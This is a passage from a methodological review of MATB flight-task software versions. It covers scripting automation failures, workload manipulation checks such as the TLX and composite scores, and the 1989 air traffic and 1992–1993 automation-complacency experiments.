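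The script is a plain text file with one instruction per line. These three lines are from the reconstruction of the 1993 block:

```
0:00:00;sysmon;start
0:00:34;sysmon;scales-1-failure;down
0:10:00;sysmon;stop
```

Each line begins with a time in hours, minutes and seconds, followed by the short name of a plugin. The first line starts the system monitoring task at the start of the session, and the last stops it after ten minutes. The middle line makes the first gauge fail at 34 seconds. Its third field gives the setting to change, listing the scales, then scale 1, then its failure state. The last field sends the pointer to the lower part of the scale. The same event in MATB-II takes six lines of XML, which wraps every item in an opening and a closing tag.

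The middle line only creates a fault. The `automaticsolver` setting determines whether the computer corrects it. The script can change any setting at any time, so a researcher can produce an automation failure by switching the solver off a second before the malfunction and back on after the time limit. To get the 1993 reliability, the researcher would leave the solver on for nine malfunctions and switch it off for seven.

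Anyone who does this should first watch the whole session as a participant would see it. OpenMATB can label a task as manual or automatic, and a label that changes just before each failure would let participants predict the failure. The scheduling display could also let them predict it, since newer releases can show a timeline for every task, including system monitoring.

OpenMATB records everything in a single log file, whereas MATB-II writes a separate file for each task. Each row of the log gives the time, the kind of entry (such as a key press, a scripted event or a performance score), the plugin, the item concerned and its value. Because all the tasks share one clock, a researcher can see whether the participant was changing pumps, retuning a radio or doing nothing in the ten seconds after an automation failure. The tracking position alone adds a row at every update, which makes the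 log so long that the researcher needs a short program to extract the scores.

The Army's program does more of this work, saving the raw data together with averages and a score from 0 to 100 for each task. The scores need checking, though. Vogl and colleagues write that a tracking error as large as the researcher's chosen range counts as zero performance, but their formula divides the error by the range and multiplies by 100, which would give that error a score of 100 and perfect tracking a score of 0. Comparing a few scores with the raw distances will show whether the program gives better tracking a higher or lower score.

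OpenMATB has changed a lot since 2020. The first release ran on Python 2.7. *OpenMATB* 1.1 moved to Python 3 and came with a ready-to-run Windows program, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code. *OpenMATB* 1.2 requires Python 3.9, which no longer receives security updates, and has a new graphics library. It also extends the automatic solver to all four tasks, checks every value in a script and lists the errors in a file.

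Version 1.2 also changed the tasks in ways that affect results. The target in the tracking task now follows the path described in 1992, which implies that earlier releases did not. The gauge pointer now freezes for 1.5 seconds after a correct response, also to match the original. The pump-rate display is now an option of the fuel task rather than a separate module, so a 2020 script that starts the old module needs editing. Copies of both 1.1 and 1.2 are in circulation on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can copy a project and leave the copy unchanged for years. A laboratory should download the program from the developers' page, check there for a release newer than 1.2, and then use the same release throughout the study.

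For a new study of missed automation failures, OpenMATB seems the best choice if someone in the laboratory can test scripts and process the log. Other researchers can inspect its code and run exactly the same session. AF-MATB needs less preparation because its automated mode already works much like the one in the 1990s studies, but outside researchers can't inspect its code, and it depends on a specific old version of MATLAB's supporting software.

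### Why results from different versions may not match

Small differences in how the versions present the tasks can change the scores, even though the versions look much alike and their makers mostly kept the original rules on purpose. Results from different versions may therefore not be interchangeable.

The shape of the screen affects tracking. The original drew the tracking task in a rectangle that filled the space between the neighbouring tasks. On a modern wide screen, that rectangle becomes much wider than it is high. Suppose it measures 600 by 300 pixels and the program scales the target's movement to fit. If the target is off centre by a tenth of the width and a tenth of the height, its distance from the centre is √(60² + 30²), or 67 pixels. In a square window of 300 by 300 pixels, the same relative error is 42 pixels. The participant may also steer differently, because sideways errors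 look bigger and are more urgent to correct. MATB-II uses a square window for tracking. OpenMATB at first offered both shapes, but version 1.2 allows only a square, because unequal proportions could distort the scores.

Gauge faults also look different in AF-MATB. In the original, the pointer of a faulty gauge moves to a new position and jitters there. In AF-MATB, it swings between the faulty and normal ranges throughout the fault. A participant who glances at the gauge during a fault can therefore see a normal reading, which can't happen in the original. A low detection rate in AF-MATB could partly reflect faults that are harder to see. The script also doesn't set the direction of the fault. The fault appears in the upper range if the pointer is moving up when it begins, and in the lower range if the pointer is moving down.

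The Army's version has no gauges. Its system monitoring task consists of four lights, and the participant responds with buttons on the joystick. A light that comes on is probably easier to notice than a pointer that has shifted slightly, and the participant doesn't have to move a hand from the joystick to the keyboard. Both differences should make detection easier, whatever the participant thinks of the automation. The fuel task also has a target level of 2,000 units instead of 2,500.

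Some versions leave out displays that participants use for planning. TSU-MATB, for example, lacks both the scheduling display and the list of pump rates. Participants who can't see a busy period coming will probably set up the pumps too late or not at all, and may then miss more gauge faults because they are managing the fuel. The position of the windows may matter less than their presence. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1997 that moving the automated task to the centre of the screen made no significant difference to performance.

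Closed code makes timing errors hard to find. In AF-MATB the pointer moves smoothly out of its normal range, so a fault becomes visible a short delay after its scheduled start. If a program starts its clock at the scheduled start, every response time includes that delay. A programmer can check this by reading the code if it is open. Otherwise the laboratory has to film the screen or attach a light sensor and compare the result with the log, which few laboratories are likely to do.

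Miller and colleagues warn that on a computer below their minimum requirements, the pointers and the target may move sluggishly, the program may freeze while it plays a message, and the recorded event times may be less reliable. The Army's program updates about 20 times a second on an ordinary computer, so it can register a response up to 50 milliseconds late. In the sample log from OpenMATB 1.2, the clock advances about every 16 milliseconds. These intervals matter little when people take several seconds to notice a gauge, but they can matter when researchers align the log with brain recordings, where a brain response may last only a fraction of a second. AF-MATB, OpenMATB and the Army's version can all send signals that mark events in such recordings.

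### What a paper should report

A downloadable script is the most useful thing a paper can include. Researchers need only the script and the release number to rerun the same sequence of events in OpenMATB. The Army's version can recreate the placement of events from the researcher's settings and a seed, a number that fixes the outcome of its random choices. A description in words, such as "16 malfunctions in ten minutes", omits when the malfunctions happened, which gauges they affected and what else was going on.

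Papers need to report the program's release as well as its name. "AF-MATB" could mean the 2010 program, which can't automate the gauges, or the 2014 one, which can. MATB-II shows its version number and date in the help menu, and Santiago-Espada and colleagues point out that sound, configuration and event files may work only with a specific version. If the researchers changed the code, they should publish their version too.

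The paper should also give the time limits that the program actually applied, which aren't always the ones the researcher entered. MATB-II replaces any limit outside its range of 10 to 60 seconds with 30 seconds. If a researcher sets the gauges to time out after 8 seconds, participants will get 30, and the detection rate will be far higher than it would be with the intended limit. Researchers can quickly check the limits in force in the program's test menu.

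Readers also need to know the input device for each task, the size and resolution of the monitor, the dimensions of the tracking window in pixels, and which windows were visible. A paper on automation should also say how many malfunctions the automation corrected and how quickly, what the participant saw when it did, and how the program scored a key press during a correction. It should define reliability too, because the word has at least two meanings among the current versions.

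Good reporting lets others repeat a study on the same software, but it doesn't show whether another version would give the same result. The published comparisons don't show this either. Vogl and colleagues compare the features of six versions, and in their table, their own program has every feature except open code. They report no test of the same people on two versions. OpenMATB's developers showed that they could rebuild the screen and events of the 1993 block, but not that people detect the same share of failures in the rebuilt version. To find out, researchers would have to test the same participants on two versions with the same script, in balanced order, and compare detection rates as well as tracking and fuel scores. Until someone does, a difference between two studies that used different versions could be due to the software, the participants or the automation.

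## Setting the workload and checking that it worked

An experimenter can schedule tasks to the second, but participants decide how much of the load they take on. For example, someone in a "high load" condition who has stopped answering the radio will be less busy than the experimenter planned. Researchers therefore need evidence, apart from the script, that participants found the high-load condition harder. This matters because a common explanation for a missed automation failure is that the participant was busy.

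### Three ways to raise the task load

Experimenters can add tasks, make events more frequent or make a task harder. Each of these changes something besides the load.

Researchers can add tasks without changing the existing ones, so they can compare scores on those tasks directly. But each new task adds a window to watch and a control to operate, and some tasks interfere with each other more than others. Rauffet, Moga and Kostenko (2024), in *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking*, had 17 people track a target for ten minutes at a time while also handling the radio, the gauges, both, or both and the fuel tanks. Participants kept the target under control with small corrections in 54 percent of the 30-second periods that the researchers classified when the second task was the gauges, but in only about 35 percent when it was the radio. Both conditions had two tasks, so the number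 of tasks is a poor measure of the load.

Raising the event rate keeps the windows and controls the same but changes what participants expect. People tend to look more often at a gauge that often fails, so they may catch a larger share of the faults when there are more of them. More events also make the scores more precise, since with a single fault in a condition, a participant's detection rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. At high rates the faults begin to overlap, and a slow response may mean that the participant was dealing with another fault.

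To make a task harder, experimenters can speed up the target, shrink the area it has to stay in, drain the tanks faster or, as Pontiggia and colleagues note, change the time allowed for a response. These changes can worsen the score even if the participant behaves exactly as before. For example, if the target area shrinks, a participant who tracks just as precisely will have a lower time-on-target score but the same RMS error.

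The fuel task can become impossible if the main tanks drain too fast. With the standard pumps, the unlimited reserve tanks can send each main tank 600 units a minute directly and another 600 through the side tank. If both main tanks lose more than 1,200 units a minute, no one can maintain their fuel levels once the side tanks are empty, and the score doesn't measure effort.

In a study of automation failures, it is usually cleanest to keep the automated task the same and vary the workload through the other tasks, because the failures are then equally frequent and equally visible at every workload level.

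### The levels in a recent study

Recent studies often change several things at once. Giolando and Adams (2026), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tested 64 people on a modified MATB-II with three levels, each lasting 7.5 minutes:

| Task | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| System monitoring | 1 event in the whole condition | 5 events a minute | 15 events a minute |
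| Manual tracking | One 45-second period | One 20-second period a minute | Two 12-second periods a minute |
| Manual resource management | 2 minutes, no pump failures | 3.5 minutes, 2 pump failures a minute | All the time, 2 or more pump failures a minute |
| Communications | 1 request and 1 reply | 2 requests and 1 reply a minute | 3 requests and 2 or more replies a minute |

The monitoring figures of one, five and fifteen cannot be compared directly, because the first is a total over 7.5 minutes and the others are rates per minute. Over 7.5 minutes, participants had one event in the underload condition, about 37 in the normal one and about 112 in the overload one. At 15 a minute, a new event starts every four seconds on average.

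Total tracking time is similar under normal load and overload, at 20 and 24 seconds a minute. The main difference is that participants have to start tracking twice as often under overload. They also had to walk between two stations, so the load included physical effort. These levels are far enough apart to produce a large difference in workload, but the design can't show which change caused it.

Each participant completed seven conditions in a row, ordered so that every possible change from one workload level to another occurred exactly once. This helps because a demanding period can affect performance in the next one. If overload always came just before underload, some of its effects would appear in the underload scores. This carry-over is called hysteresis and is the subject of *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*.

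Event counts can also understate the workload. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), the two load levels had 9 and 18 "primary" events per trial, but these counts exclude the pump failures that some gauge faults caused. The paper labels the 9-event level as high load and the 18-event level as low load, presumably by mistake.

### Arnegard's three experiments

Arnegard raised the workload only by adding tasks, so she first needed to know how people performed on each task alone. In her baseline experiment, 40 students each did one task for 24 minutes, with ten students on each task. Those on system monitoring had 24 light faults and 24 gauge faults, and those on communications had 12 messages. Tracking improved over roughly the first 12 minutes, and responses to the red light became faster in the last eight minutes. She found no significant change in the other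 scores, though with only ten people per task she could easily have missed a modest change.

Her second experiment tested whether the levels felt different. Sixteen graduate students did the battery for 64 minutes at four levels. The low level consisted of system monitoring and resource management. One middle level added communications and the other added tracking, while the high level had all four tasks. Every four minutes, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The ratings differed significantly between all four levels. Her test treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which overstates the evidence, but the overall difference is large enough to remain significant under a much stricter test.

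People also differ in how they use the scale. In the figures in her appendix, differences between participants account for nearly half of the variation in the ratings, and the load level accounts for about a third. A rating of 60 from one person and 50 from another is therefore weak evidence that the first was busier. Comparing the same person's ratings at different load levels is much safer.

Participants made fewer pump changes when the load was higher. Arnegard reported no significant loss of accuracy on the fuel task and concluded that participants might be developing a more efficient strategy. But the table in her appendix marks the increase in fuel error as significant, so some participants may instead have paid less attention to the tanks.

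The main experiment tested 24 students at the same four levels. They did two 64-minute sessions on one day and another two sessions two days later. Adding the radio to the other three tasks raised tracking error by about 12 percent. Adding tracking to the other three slowed responses to the radio from about 2.2 to 3.2 seconds. Participants missed about 10 percent of gauge faults at the low level and 15 percent at the high level. Fuel error was significantly higher only when participants had all four tasks.

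Participants made about 57 pump changes per eight-minute block at the low workload level and 53 with the radio added, but only about 35 whenever they also had to track. With tracking but no radio, they kept the fuel about as close to its target as at the low level, with far fewer pump changes. The idea of a more efficient strategy fits better here, though some of the extra changes at the low level may just have been fine-tuning by people with time to spare.

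### Why participants did worse on the lights at low load

Arnegard expected participants to miss more signals at high load. They did miss more on the gauges, but their performance on the lights was worst at low load, when they responded most slowly to the red light and most often missed the green light going out.

She proposed that participants used the quiet periods to work on the fuel tanks and perhaps prepare for busier times. The tanks are at the lower right of the screen and the lights at the upper left, so people concentrating on the fuel would notice the lights less. Participants also made more pump changes at low load, which fits this explanation. However, they detected gauge faults better at low load, even though the gauges are directly below the lights. If they had only been looking away from that corner, they should have missed more gauge faults too.

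The effect on the red light was also very small, about a tenth of a second. The effect on the green light looks much bigger, partly because of the script. In the version printed in Arnegard's appendix, the green light goes out four times in each low-load block and only twice in each high-load block. Arnegard analysed the number of misses, not the share of signals missed. Participants missed an average of 0.47 green signals per low-load block, nearly three times the 0.16 they missed per high-load block. If she kept the same blocks and only changed their order between participants, they missed about 12 percent of the green signals at low load and 8 percent at high load.

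The script doesn't fully explain the difference, since the blocks with the radio added also had four green signals and participants missed only about 4 percent of them. But in the low-load block, the green light first goes out one second after the block begins, when participants may still be adjusting to the change of tasks. All the pumps are also off at the start of a session. If about a third of participants missed that first signal, that would account for the difference. This is only a possibility, because the published averages don't show which signals participants missed.

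The result is therefore weak evidence that low workload makes people worse at monitoring. It better supports giving each workload level the same number of each kind of event, at comparable moments, whenever researchers raise the load by adding tasks.

### The baseline at the Catholic University

Parasuraman and colleagues ran their own baseline before they studied automation. In the pilot study that compared the mouse with the joystick, 12 people did only the tracking task. They did it for five minutes at each of three speeds, then for three more five-minute blocks at the middle speed. The researchers expected further improvement but found none, and concluded that people need only modest practice on this task.

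In the main baseline study, eight students did all seven possible combinations of tracking, gauge monitoring and fuel management, spending ten minutes on each combination. Half started with single tasks and ended with all three together, and the other half went in reverse order.

On average, participants took about 1.5 seconds longer to respond to gauge faults when they also did the tracking task, and 1.75 seconds longer when they managed the fuel instead. With all three tasks, they took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds longer than with two.

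Tracking showed a different pattern. Compared with tracking alone, RMS error rose by 134 pixels when students also monitored the gauges, by 205 when they also managed the fuel, and by only 206 when they did both. The students seem to have put tracking first when they were busiest, so tracking error alone could have led a researcher to conclude that all three tasks together were no more demanding than tracking and fuel management.

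Adding the fuel task made scores on the other tasks worse, so it evidently took effort, even though its own score varied too much between people to show this. The study had eight people, too few to give reliable figures for each combination, but it shows why a check on the load should include every task.

### How the battery asks about workload

Hart and Staveland published the TLX in 1988. It divides workload into mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the version that Arnegard describes, the rating screen replaces the battery at a time set in the script. All the tasks pause, so the tanks stop draining and the target stops drifting. The screen shows six scales, each with a pointer that starts in the middle, at 50. Participants move the pointers in steps of five points with the mouse or the arrow keys, and can change their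 answers before returning to the tasks.

The right-hand end of the scale means "high" on five of the scales but "poor" on the performance scale, so participants who think they did well should give performance a low number. Those who miss this will make an easy condition look harder. The pointers start at 50 and the screen closes after a maximum time, so a participant who hasn't moved them by then may leave a row of 50s, which looks like moderate workload. Researchers should check for such rows before averaging.

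For the full score, participants also compare the scales in pairs. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) describes the procedure. There are 15 possible pairs, and for each one the participant chooses the scale that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, so the weights add up to 15:

TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

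Here each r is a rating and each w its weight. Suppose a participant gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65, while the plain average of the six ratings is 50. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for identical answers, so a paper should state which score it used. The same 2025 paper cites research suggesting that a single rating of overall workload would also be a good estimate. It also cites critics who argue that one combined score can hide what made the task demanding, which is a good reason for studies using the battery to publish the six ratings too. If only physical demand rises, for example, the extra load may come mostly from moving the joystick.

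A workload rating taken every few minutes relies less on memory than one taken at the end of an hour, but each interruption gives participants a rest. In a long test of how people monitor without a break, it is better to wait until the end of each block.

### Checking the load through performance

A drop in performance at the higher level supports the ratings, but the scores are often inconsistent. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) tested 72 students on OpenMATB at three workload levels. At higher levels, gauge and light faults and radio messages were more frequent, the tracking target was smaller and the tanks drained faster. The students did an eight-minute block at each level and rated it on the TLX afterwards. Their ratings and response times rose with the load. Accuracy fell on tracking and fuel management but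 improved on communications and, from the low to the moderate level, on system monitoring.

The scoring probably explains some of this. The researchers scored tracking by time inside the target area, which was smaller at high load. For system monitoring, they subtracted false alarms from hits and divided by the number of events. A participant who catches every fault but makes one stray key press a minute scores zero with one fault a minute and 90 percent with ten. The same number of mistakes therefore lowers the score more at low load. More frequent faults may also have kept participants more alert. The longer response times are clearer evidence of a higher load than the changes in accuracy are.

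A composite score combines the tasks into one number. *Operational testing of a figure of merit for overall task performance* describes an early one, tested on 12 people who did 20 minutes at each of three load levels. Because the tasks have different units, each score first becomes a standard score:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

A standardized score of 1 means one standard deviation above the mean. Researchers reverse the sign for errors and response times, so that higher is always better, and then combine the scores across tasks. The mean and standard deviation should be calculated from all the load levels together. If researchers calculate them separately for each level, the average at every level is zero and the effect of load disappears.

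Composite scores are useful when people divide their effort in different ways. One participant may neglect the radio task and another the fuel task, so the average score on each task changes little even though both participants are struggling. Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance*, compared performance with blood flow at the front of the brain, measured with light sensors on the head. A balanced composite score correlated strongly with blood flow, while scores on single tasks and the difficulty level itself had weak or non-significant correlations with it.

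The drawback of a composite score is that a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. A participant whose tracking is one standard deviation better than average and whose fuel management is one worse gets the same score as someone who is average on both. The composite also treats the tasks as equally important. The experimenter can make this more realistic by giving participants a common unit for all the tasks, as in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, where they lost money for every second that any part of the system was outside its normal state. In a study of automation failures, the composite should cover only the manual tasks, because failure detection is the outcome that the load is supposed to explain.

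### What physiological measures add

Physiological measures don't interrupt the tasks, and they can show effort that isn't visible in performance. But *Exploring Multitasking Performance and Fatigue with the MATB-II* (Ngo, Rauffet and Banks, 2022) reviewed eye, heart and brain measures and found mixed results.

The measures can conflict even within one study. In the experiment by Rauffet and colleagues, pupils were widest and eye movements most frequent when participants had all four tasks. But heart rate variability, which usually falls under strain, was lowest with only tracking and the gauges, which by that measure would make a two-task condition the most demanding. The eye movements aren't conclusive either, since people with more windows to look at will move their eyes more, however hard they are working.

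Sale and colleagues had a similar problem with facial movements recorded by an ordinary webcam. Mouth movements increased with workload, but participants answered the radio aloud and had more messages to answer at higher workloads, so the increase may reflect more talking rather than more mental effort.

The researchers also trained a computer program to recognise the three load levels from head and face movements. It was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a program that used performance scores and 33 percent for guessing. The 85 percent is probably too high, because they divided the recordings into one-minute windows that overlapped by half, then assigned the windows at random to training or testing. As a result, half of the video in many test windows was also in the training data. When tested on people who were not in the training data, the program was right only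 43 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the one that used performance scores.

Each participant had also done a two-minute block at each level beforehand. In another test, programs trained only on a person's short blocks recognised the load in the same person's eight-minute blocks just 37 percent of the time. Each level had only one long block, so the more successful programs may partly have learned how a person happened to sit and move during those eight minutes. For now, a webcam can't replace ratings and performance as a check on the load.

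Giolando and Adams used body sensors to forecast workload up to four minutes ahead. They needed the previous four minutes of data to forecast overall workload four minutes ahead with a correlation of 0.5, the level they considered acceptable. They compared the forecasts with values from IMPRINT Pro, a program that estimates workload from a description of the tasks. A good match therefore shows that sensors can predict the planned load, which is useful for a system that adapts to its operator, but not that participants experienced the load as planned.

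### Practice and strategy

People new to the battery find everything demanding, and practice can affect performance more than workload does. In Arnegard's main experiment, participants missed about 20 percent of gauge faults in the first hour and 8 percent in the fourth. The difference between her low and high workload levels was only about five percentage points. If an experimenter gave everyone the high level first and the low level last, practice alone could produce an apparent workload effect more than twice as large as the real one.

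Responses to the radio stopped improving after the first hour of practice, while tracking and gauge monitoring improved until the third. Average fuel error never changed significantly. Participants had about 50 minutes of training before the first hour, so tracking and gauge monitoring took nearly three hours in total to level off.

This is much longer than the baselines suggested. When people did only the tracking task, their performance levelled off after about 12 minutes in Arnegard's first experiment, and within the first part of the session in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues. Practising tasks separately evidently doesn't teach people to combine them. They also have to learn when they can safely leave one task for another, and they can only learn this with several tasks running.

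Some of the improvement may have come from participants learning when some of the faults would occur. Arnegard used the same 64-minute script in all four sessions, and the second block at each level repeats the events of the first, so participants had seen every block eight times by the end. New scripts with the same number of events would prevent that learning.

Strategy also changes the workload, because a participant who treats the two main tanks as one system makes one decision instead of two. About half of Arnegard's participants kept the levels of the two tanks closely matched in the first hour, and three quarters did in the third and fourth. Average TLX ratings fell from 55 after the first session to 46 after the last, although the script had not changed. The change in strategy may have lowered the ratings, but so could ordinary practice. She took only one rating per session, so she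 couldn't test whether people who matched the tanks found the busiest periods easier.

The study by Parasuraman and colleagues shows how too little training can distort a comparison of workloads. Students who started with single tasks first did the fuel task alone, and their errors in this easiest condition were extremely high. Those who started with all three tasks had practised the fuel task for 30 minutes before they did it alone, and their errors rose with the load as expected. Inexperience hid the effect of the load in the first group and probably exaggerated it in the second, because that group's hardest condition was also its first.

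Sale and colleagues gave different participants different orders, using all six possible orders of their three levels. This prevents practice from always favouring one level, but it doesn't remove the extra variation that practice causes. Their participants practised each task for one minute and all four together for two minutes, and had to reach 80 percent accuracy before continuing. A required standard is better than a fixed time because people learn at different speeds, but someone can meet it and still be improving quickly. A stricter rule would be to continue practice until scores are about the same on several full-battery blocks in a row.

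Long training tires people. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which time on task and time of day impaired system monitoring but not tracking or resource management. Fatigue late in a session could therefore be mistaken for a difficulty specific to monitoring. Training on one day and testing on another reduces this risk.

### Signs that the manipulation failed

The clearest warning sign is that TLX ratings depend on block order rather than workload level. If participants rate their first block as the most demanding regardless of its level, they needed more practice. Researchers should also check each participant's ratings, because the average can be higher for the "high" level even if a quarter of participants rated it as easier than the "low" one.

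Scores near the maximum can also hide a change in workload. If participants detect 98 percent of gauge faults at low load and 97 percent at high load, the researcher can't tell from the detection rate whether the load changed and has to rely on response times and workload ratings. If the ratings rise while all the scores stay the same, the manipulation may still have worked, since people can often keep up their performance by trying harder.

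The opposite pattern, in which scores fall but ratings of effort don't rise, suggests that people have stopped trying or that the scoring has become stricter. Counting unanswered events can help distinguish the two. Bracken and colleagues found that participants increasingly ignored events as the difficulty increased, about equally on all the tasks, but didn't consistently make more errors. A participant who leaves half the radio messages unanswered has lowered their own task load, so the "high" condition may be no busier for them than the moderate one.

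In a study of automation, the manual tasks provide the most important check. Suppose that participants miss more automation failures at high load, but their manual scores, response times and ratings are the same as at low load. The researcher then has no evidence that they were busier, and should look for another cause, such as failures that happened at different times in the high-load and low-load scripts.

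## Scripting an automation that fails: the design of 1992 and 1993

Parasuraman's group designed its experiment on automation failures after a study of air traffic control had found little sign that people stop watching an imperfect computer. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning aids that would warn controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The aids would miss some conflicts, which controllers would have to find themselves. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether people with such an aid would still notice the conflicts it missed.

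### The air traffic study

Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to detect nine events every half hour. In three of them, an aircraft's altitude changed to three Xs, which was easy to see. In the other six, two aircraft on the same path were suddenly at the same altitude, which students could detect only by comparing the numbers. Each event lasted 90 seconds unless the student responded.

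Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message whenever it detected two aircraft at the same altitude. It missed two of the 24 such events in a session, one about 15 minutes in and one near the end, so its reliability was about 92 percent.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to become dependent on the aid. They thought these students would miss more of the two unannounced conflicts than the unaided students and take longer to find them, especially late in the session. But every student found the early conflict, and 15 of the 20 aided students found the late one, which came in the last half hour, compared with 16 of the 20 unaided students. Both groups got worse with time by about the same amount.

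The aid slowed people down at first. Aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the early conflict, twice as long as unaided students, who took 14.1 seconds. For the late conflict, the averages were 26.0 seconds with the aid and 23.9 seconds without it, not a significant difference. The researchers had predicted a small difference early and a large one late.

This is weak evidence that such aids are harmless. With 20 students in each group, the results for the late conflict are compatible with anything from a modest improvement in detection to a drop of about 30 percentage points. Thackray and Touchstone wrote that answers for real control rooms might require long field studies. They suggested that their students had stayed alert because the instructions called backing up the computer an important part of the job. The two groups also gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness.

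The students also had nothing else to do. A pilot supervises automation while flying, talking on the radio and managing other systems. If people neglect automation mainly because other tasks need their attention, an imperfect aid should do little harm to someone who is only monitoring and more harm to someone who is busy. The MATB let researchers test both cases with the same gauges.

### What happened in a ten-minute block

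Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43 in the study they reported to the US Navy in 1992. The participants did the tracking and resource management tasks by hand while the computer did the system monitoring task.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable intervals, an average of one every 37.5 seconds. Each of the four gauges malfunctioned four times, and across all four the pointer shifted up eight times and down eight times. Participants therefore couldn't improve their scores by watching only one gauge or looking for shifts in only one direction.

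When the automation detected a malfunction, a red warning light came on above the gauges and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. The participant's keys did not work during this time, so, unlike in AF-MATB, a late reaction to a real fault could not count as a false alarm.

When the automation failed, the red light stayed off and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to press the key for that gauge. If the participant did nothing in that time, the computer reset the gauge.

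With this limit, a participant who glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault will catch 80 percent of the failures by looking every 12.5 seconds, 50 percent by looking every 20 seconds and 33 percent by looking every 30 seconds. Looking away for several seconds longer can therefore greatly reduce detection.

### The four schedules

Participants completed 12 blocks in four sessions of three. In one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5 percent for half the participants and 56.25 percent for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, with half the participants starting at each level. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off for everyone to simulate a complete breakdown.

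| Schedule | Failures in each of blocks 1 to 10 | Total in blocks 1 to 10 | Failures in each of blocks 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 70 | 16 |
| Variable, high first | 2, 7, 2, 7 and so on | 45 | 16 |
| Variable, low first | 7, 2, 7, 2 and so on | 45 | 16 |

This arrangement separates the consistency of the automation from its average reliability. In every block, half of each group had two failures to find and half had seven. Over the first ten blocks, people in both groups had an average of 45 failures to find, so a difference between the groups can't be due to one having had more failures overall.

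Before the experiment, participants practised all three tasks manually for ten minutes, and the researchers asked them to give the tasks equal attention. The researchers then told participants that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should focus on the tracking and fuel tasks. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and respond to anything it missed.

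These instructions differ from the ones in the air traffic study, which presented backing up the computer as an important part of the job. The researchers told participants using the MATB to concentrate on something else, which gave them a reason to look at the gauges less often. Both MATB groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain a difference between them, but they could lower detection in both. This matters to the dispute over whether a low detection rate shows complacency.

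### Why constant reliability should be worse

The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device in a particular context and strengthens each time they encounter it in the same way. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that produce it, and Parasuraman and colleagues noted that all of these can occur in an automated cockpit.

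By this argument, a participant whose automation behaves the same way in every block soon forms a fixed opinion of how well it works. Nothing later challenges that opinion, so they look at the gauges less. If the automation is instead good in one block and poor in the next, the participant has more reason to keep an open mind, and therefore to keep checking the gauges.

The researchers predicted that the two groups would detect about the same share of failures at first and then gradually diverge. They expected participants to become complacent about automation whose reliability was constant but clearly imperfect. Another hypothesis is that people become complacent because automation is very reliable. The design can test both ideas because the constant group had a high and a low level of reliability.

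### Detection under constant and variable reliability

The groups diverged after the first block. In that block, the difference between them was not significant, with an F value of 2.67. (F compares the difference between groups with the variation among people in the same group.) In each of the other 11 blocks, F was at least 8.99 and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level. After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80 percent of the failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low.

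Later writers usually summarise the result as average detection rates of about 82 percent under variable reliability and 33 percent under constant reliability. Neither average appears in the text of the 1992 report, which shows the detection rates in a graph. The only figure it gives for them is "exceeding 80%", which is consistent with 82 percent. It describes the rate under constant reliability only as a "low level", so a calculation that depends on exactly 33 percent needs a source that prints that number.

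*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal paper that made the design famous, reported that the effect began at about 20 minutes. The 1992 report had already found a significant difference in the second block, which covers minutes 10 to 20. Either way, the effect appeared early in the two hours, but a study with a single ten-minute block would probably miss it.

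Several other explanations for the difference seem unlikely. Both groups had detected a similarly high share of faults during manual practice, so the variable group had not been better at monitoring from the start. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the variable group had not gained its accuracy by responding more slowly. Tracking and fuel management did not differ significantly either, so the researchers concluded that the variable group had not neglected these manual tasks to watch the gauges.

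That last conclusion is less certain for the fuel task, because fuel scores in the group's baseline study varied too much to show even the effect of adding whole tasks. The tracking scores are better evidence, because tracking error in the baseline study clearly rose when participants also had to monitor the gauges.

The gap may also have widened because participants got no signal when they missed a failure. If the automation corrects nine malfunctions in a block and leaves seven, someone who catches six of the seven knows of 15 malfunctions, and the automation seems to have handled 60 percent of them. Someone who catches only two knows of 11, and the automation seems to have handled 82 percent. People who rarely look therefore get a more favourable impression of the automation, which could lead them to look even less. The experiment didn't test this, but an experimenter could by telling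 half the participants after each block how many failures they had missed.

Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, reported the same pattern in 24 people without pilot training, who detected significantly fewer failures when reliability was constant. The tasks, number of participants and research group match those of the 1992 study, so this paper may describe the same people rather than an independent replication.

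### Why the level of reliability seemed not to matter

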